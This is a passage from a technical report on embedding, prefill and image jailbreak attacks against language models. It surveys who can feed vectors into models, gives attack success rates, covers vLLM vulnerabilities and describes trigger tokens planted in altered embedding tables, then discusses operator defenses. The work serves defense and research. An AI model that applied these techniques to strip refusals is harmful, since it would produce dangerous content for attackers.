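Limiting the distance from real token embeddings is more useful. If the limit is less than half the distance between the two closest tokens, every permitted vector is within the limit of exactly one token. A defender could then convert the attacker's input to text and filter it, and adversarial training could use the same set of vectors that the attacker may use. But even a small region can hold a lot of information, as Khashabi and colleagues showed with constrained soft prompts. At a fixed precision, shrinking the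 permitted range of each number to a twentieth removes only about 4.3 bits per number, or about 18,000 of the 65,536 bits in a Llama 3 8B embedding.

A limit also lets us ask for a guarantee. Existing guarantees concern text. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually, and instead offers a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to other defenses of this type. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly removes parts of the user's text while leaving the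 system prompt and chat formatting intact.

The last of these papers points out that the usual guarantee for image classifiers, which relies on adding Gaussian noise, doesn't carry over to discrete text. It does apply to vectors, but the numbers are discouraging. Suppose a system adds noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs the model on many noisy copies, and refuses if most copies lead to a refusal. If a share p of the copies do, no change to the input shorter than

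R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the decision, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, R is 2.33σ. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, however, the noise has a typical length of 64σ. To guarantee resistance to a change equal to 10% of an embedding's length, the noise would have to be about 2.7 times as long as the embedding itself, and the model could probably no longer read the request.

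## Who can supply embeddings to open and API-served models

To carry out an embedding attack, a user must be able to pass vectors into the model. Whether they can do this depends on who runs the model and which kinds of input the software accepts.

| Access | What the user controls | What the operator can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Everything, including the weights | Everything, but the user is the operator |
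| Text-only API | Text | Input and output text |
| Server that accepts prompt vectors | Text and vectors | The vectors as numbers, and the output text |
| Image or audio input | Pixels or sound | The file and the output text |
| Hosted tuning | Training examples | The examples, the tuned model and its output |
| Model file with an altered embedding table | Text, including a token with a planted vector | The model file, and input and output text |

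### Downloaded weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can insert vectors at any position or layer. They can also edit the weights, switch off any filters and write the first words of the response, and the publisher sees none of it. An attacker with this access therefore has simpler options than an embedding attack.

Schwinn and colleagues' attack took less memory than fine-tuning and needed no harmful answers to train on. Arditi and colleagues' edit doesn't need harmful answers either, and it doesn't need gradients because it only records activations. An attacker has to make that edit only once per model, and often someone else has already published the result. Vectors are easy to remove, but anyone who keeps a copy of the original weights can undo a weight edit just as easily. Reversibility matters more on a shared server, where users can't edit the weights but may be able to add vectors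 to their own requests.

Prefilling is simpler than either method. The user writes the beginning of the model's response, and the model continues it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 strategies for writing the opening on 50 open-weight models. The main test had 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each strategy got five tries per request, and a try counted as a success only if two automatic judges both rated the response as strongly helpful.

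The best single strategy for each model succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. With all 23 strategies available, success was close to 100% for nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the large recent models, at 75%. Using all the strategies allows 115 tries per request, which raises success even without prefilling. When the researchers made each request to DeepSeek-R1 115 times without prefilling, it gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

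Embedding attacks usually try to make the model begin its response by agreeing to the request and restating it. Struppek and colleagues wrote such openings directly into the responses of six recent models. These openings succeeded on an average of 47.1% of requests, compared with 19.6% for generic agreement and 73.7% for the best strategy. An embedding attack that produces its target opening on a recent model may therefore still fail about half the time. It could do better if the vectors, which stay in the input, keep influencing the model after the opening.

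Prefilling can make a model less capable. It worked on gpt-oss-120b mainly when it skipped the model's reasoning stage, which lowered the score on a set of mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 points. A prefill written specifically for this model kept the reasoning stage, succeeded on 92.2% of harmful requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

Models with edited weights gave harmful answers about as often as prefilled models, but answer quality differed. Struppek and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare the best response from each method. For gpt-oss-120b, it rated the prefilled response better in 86.9% of cases. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it rated the edited model's response better in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. The comparison favors prefilling because the researchers could choose among up to 115 prefilled responses per request but only five from an edited model.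 The Qwen results are therefore stronger evidence, and they suggest that changing the weights sometimes gives an attacker better answers than any input-only method the researchers tested.

### Text-only APIs

Users of a text-only API can send only tokens, and optimized suffixes have mostly failed to transfer to recent closed models. The operator can read and filter everything users send before it reaches the model.

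Some APIs also allow prefilling, which needs no vectors. Anthropic used to recommend it for controlling the format of answers, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. According to Agno's developer changelog, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Anthropic's current API reference, *Create a Message*, describes input messages made of text and images. The API returns an error if a request to a model without prefill support ends in a partial response. The one exception is that when a model refuses partway through a response, the developer can have another model continue it, but only from the text the API has already sent.

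### Servers that accept prompt vectors

Companies that serve open-weight models often use an open-source program called vLLM. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes an option that lets users send vectors in place of text, which the operator has to turn on when starting the server. In version 0.13.0, vLLM accepted these vectors only through its Completions API, which passes the input to the model without adding chat formatting. The current version also accepts them through the Chat API, in any message and at any position relative to the text.

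AWS and NVIDIA also build on the same option. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* suggests it for vectors already computed by another system, such as an image encoder or a document search system. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents it as a privacy feature because customers can convert confidential text to vectors before sending it. This adds little privacy if the vectors are the model's ordinary token embeddings, since anyone with the embedding table can look up each vector's token.

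The best-known problems with this option are software vulnerabilities unrelated to safety training. *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published in November 2025, describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.10.2 until the patch in 0.11.1. vLLM loaded sparse tensors, which store only some entries of an array together with their positions, without checking those positions. PyTorch, the library vLLM relies on, did not check them by default either. A position outside the array could make the server write to the wrong part of its memory, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run their own code on it.

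*Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) quotes the security company Wiz as saying that any user with API access could exploit the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* listed no known exploitation as of November 24, 2025.

The patch only switched prompt vectors off by default and did not fix the cause, so attackers could still crash servers that had the option on, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. In June 2026 NVD added a separate record for the versions that had stayed vulnerable. The history of the default is slightly unclear, because a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Prompt_embeds usage in vllm openai completion api* had told users to switch the option on before the flaw became public. Perhaps the older software loaded the vectors before checking whether the option was on.

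OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) reports a third flaw, which could be triggered without malformed data. A request made up only of prompt vectors could shut down the whole server if the model used M-RoPE, a position-encoding method used in some models that accept images. Until version 0.24.0, any user allowed to send completion requests could do this.

None of these patches stops an embedding attack. An attack vector has the right shape and contains ordinary numbers, so it passes the same checks as any other vector, and the server then does the same computation as a local copy of the model. Results from local experiments should therefore hold on a server with the same weights. An attacker would still need a copy of those weights to train the vectors. The Completions API on such a server is also a risk, because it lets users write the start of the response in plain text.

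### Images and audio

A model that reads images has an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a series of vectors. These vectors enter the language model alongside the text embeddings and generally don't match any token. Anyone who can upload a picture can therefore supply inputs that typed text can't produce, but only those the encoder can produce from a picture. Audio models work similarly. According to *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests*, vLLM can also accept image, video and audio vectors that the user has computed in advance, so image vectors don't have to come from a real picture.

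An attacker with access to the weights can adjust an image's pixels by gradient descent, which works well on open models. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports success on 84% of harmful requests to Qwen3-VL 8B, 86% to InternVL3.5 8B and 98% to Gemma 3 12B. Text alone succeeded on 5 to 6%.

Attackers can't compute gradients on a closed model, so they must build a jailbreak image on an open one and hope it transfers. For years, this mostly failed. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) studied more than 40 models and found no image that worked broadly. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) found that these attacks depend on very specific features of the source model, so even small differences in the weights can stop them from working.

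*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) offers an explanation for why vectors transfer poorly between models, and it also applies to soft prompts. Suppose two models give the same output for every input, but the second represents everything in rotated coordinates. Text has the same effect on both, but a vector δ that changes the first model's output by w·δ changes the second's by w·Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the second change is on average about 1.2% as large as the first and has the opposite sign half the time.

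They also trained universal soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight language models and tried each on other models of the same width. Nearly all of these transfers failed, and the few that worked were between models with closely aligned representations. Images can also fail to transfer, because each model learns its own way of translating them into its embedding space.

Pictures can also show things that every model recognizes, which may have made transfer easier. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one image while randomly moving, rotating and rescaling it and penalizing fine-grained noise. Patterns resembling letters appeared in the image. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, it succeeded 57.6% of the time on open models it had not been trained on, compared with 29.9% for an image trained without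 these constraints.

Transfer to closed models has also improved. The table includes a third study, *Seeing No Evil* (2026), which tested images made on an older Qwen model.

| Study | Closed model | Success, % | Comparison, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 41.9 | 17.3 (request drawn as text in an image) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1 | 19.7 (same) |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano | 38.8 | 26.0 (no attack) |
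| Cui and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0 | 28.0 (no attack) |
| Cui and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | 16.0 | 6.0 (no attack) |
| *Seeing No Evil* | GPT-4o | 17.0 | 10.0 (earlier image attack) |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.6 | 5.9 (same) |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8 | 11.6 (same) |

The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most current, but they overstate the danger. The test set includes requests for financial advice and legal opinions, and the attack on GPT-5.6 succeeded for about 60% of the financial requests and 56% of the legal ones. Cui and colleagues left such topics out of one of their tests because a high success rate on them could be misleading. Zhang and colleagues also trained small classifiers on a target model's responses to earlier attack images to predict when it would refuse. This requires many queries to the target, which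 its operator might notice.

Cui and colleagues' attack adds text instructions as well as an image, so the image may not account for all of the gains on the three small closed models. On open models, the instructions without the image succeeded on 25.5% of AdvBench requests. Cui and colleagues also tested the closed models on a milder set of requests.

For audio, the evidence is mostly about open models. The attack in *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) assumes access to the weights. *GRM* (2026) found that altered recordings usually worked best on the model they were made for. Recordings made for Qwen2.5-Omni were a partial exception. They succeeded about 70% of the time on two other open models, but their speech was harder to transcribe. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) included two closed models, GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Persuasive wording and tone of voice worked somewhat better on these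 models than directly altering the sound.

### Hosted prompt tuning and fine-tuning

A provider can train a soft prompt for a customer without accepting vectors from them. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the vectors and adds them to the customer's requests. The customer controls the vectors only through the examples, and the provider can read the examples and test the result. This is much safer than accepting arbitrary vectors, but a small number of examples can still be enough to remove refusal, and honest customers can weaken refusal by accident. Zheng and colleagues did so with a soft prompt meant to make Llama 2 Chat safer.

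Hosted fine-tuning raises the same problem with more trained parameters. Qi and colleagues (2023), whom Struppek and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning can compromise safety even when the customer doesn't intend it. Someone who can fine-tune a hosted model has little reason to use an embedding attack, because training on harmful examples removes refusal at least as well. In both cases, the provider can protect against this by screening the examples and measuring refusals before deploying the tuned model.

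### Model files with altered token embeddings

The embedding table is part of the model file, so anyone who republishes a model can replace a token's vector with a learned one. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) trained a vector on ten examples and assigned it to a chosen token. Whenever that token appears in the text, the model receives the learned vector. A person can therefore apply the soft prompt by typing the token, even through a text-only API, if the API provider has installed the altered file.

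They tested one learned vector on 100 harmful requests that they had not used in training:

| Model | Learned vector, % | Text suffix (GCG), % |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 51 |
| Vicuna 13B | 95 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 60 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82 | 30 |

Using more vectors raised the Llama 2 figure to 88%. The suffix results are probably too low, because memory limits forced the researchers to run a smaller search than usual. Zou and colleagues' suffix did far better on Llama 2.

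The same method can reproduce a style. A vector trained on ten examples made Llama 2 answer like a pirate on 98 or 99 of 100 questions, depending on the test set. Llama 2 could already write this way, so the vector again selected an existing skill. Other vectors made models repeat a false political claim or reveal their hidden system prompts.

Yang and colleagues replaced one row of the embedding table and describe the model's weights as unchanged, although the table is also made of learned weights. When the trigger was absent, the model's scores on a standard language benchmark were exactly the same as before, so ordinary testing would miss the change. This depends on the model's design, because some models also use the table to choose their output tokens, and changing a row would then change how likely the model is to write that token.

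Checking the file is more reliable than testing the model. Someone with the original can compare the two embedding tables row by row, and a single altered row stands out. This is harder if the republished model was fine-tuned, because many rows may differ for legitimate reasons. Promptfoo's *Soft Prompt Model Hijack*, an entry in a catalog of vulnerabilities, recommends downloading from trusted distributors and verifying the files. Filtering the input is a poor substitute. One tool that deletes out-of-place words removed 99% of triggers that were odd characters, but only 3% of those that were ordinary words.

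### What an operator can restrict, log and test

A text filter cannot check input sent as vectors. According to NVIDIA, its Dynamo software, which passes requests to vLLM, checks only the encoding and size of prompt vectors and skips tokenization. NVIDIA also says that NIM, another of its products, may report zero input tokens for these requests. Usage limits based on that count could miss them.

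The simplest protection is to leave embedding input off, or to allow it only for trusted users on a server with the latest patches. An operator who needs it can look up every vector in the embedding table. If each one matches a token exactly, apart from rounding, the operator can recover the text and filter it as usual. Looking up the nearest token for vectors that don't match is not enough, as Khashabi and colleagues showed with soft prompts. Rejecting every vector without an exact match would block those attacks, but it would also block tuned soft prompts and vectors from other encoders, which are the main reasons to accept embeddings.

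The operator can store a set of approved tuned soft prompts on the server and let users choose among them by name. Before approving a soft prompt, the operator can combine it with a fixed set of harmful requests and count the refusals. This test should expose a universal attack, which works even on requests it was not trained on. The test may miss vectors made for one request or vectors that work only alongside particular text.

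Logging embeddings is possible, but they take much more space than text. A prompt of 1,000 vectors with 4,096 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, takes about 8 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the same number of text tokens. An investigator can rerun a suspicious request if the log includes the vectors, the rest of the input and the model version.

Output filters still work because the model's response is text, whether the input was text or embeddings. If users can see the model's reasoning, the filters need to check it as well as the final answer. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, several reasoning models wrote detailed harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. A filter could also miss a disguised answer, and the pirate experiment suggests that one vector can control a response's style as well as its content.

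Attack images are hard to screen out. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tried to distinguish them from harmless photographs by pixel complexity and compressed file size. Neither measure was reliable, at least for the type of attack they tested, which arranges many small pictures in a grid. A list of known attack images wouldn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues found two images that worked on Qwen3-VL and a curved path of images between them, and all 21 points they sampled along the path also worked. They report that these images remain effective after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring.
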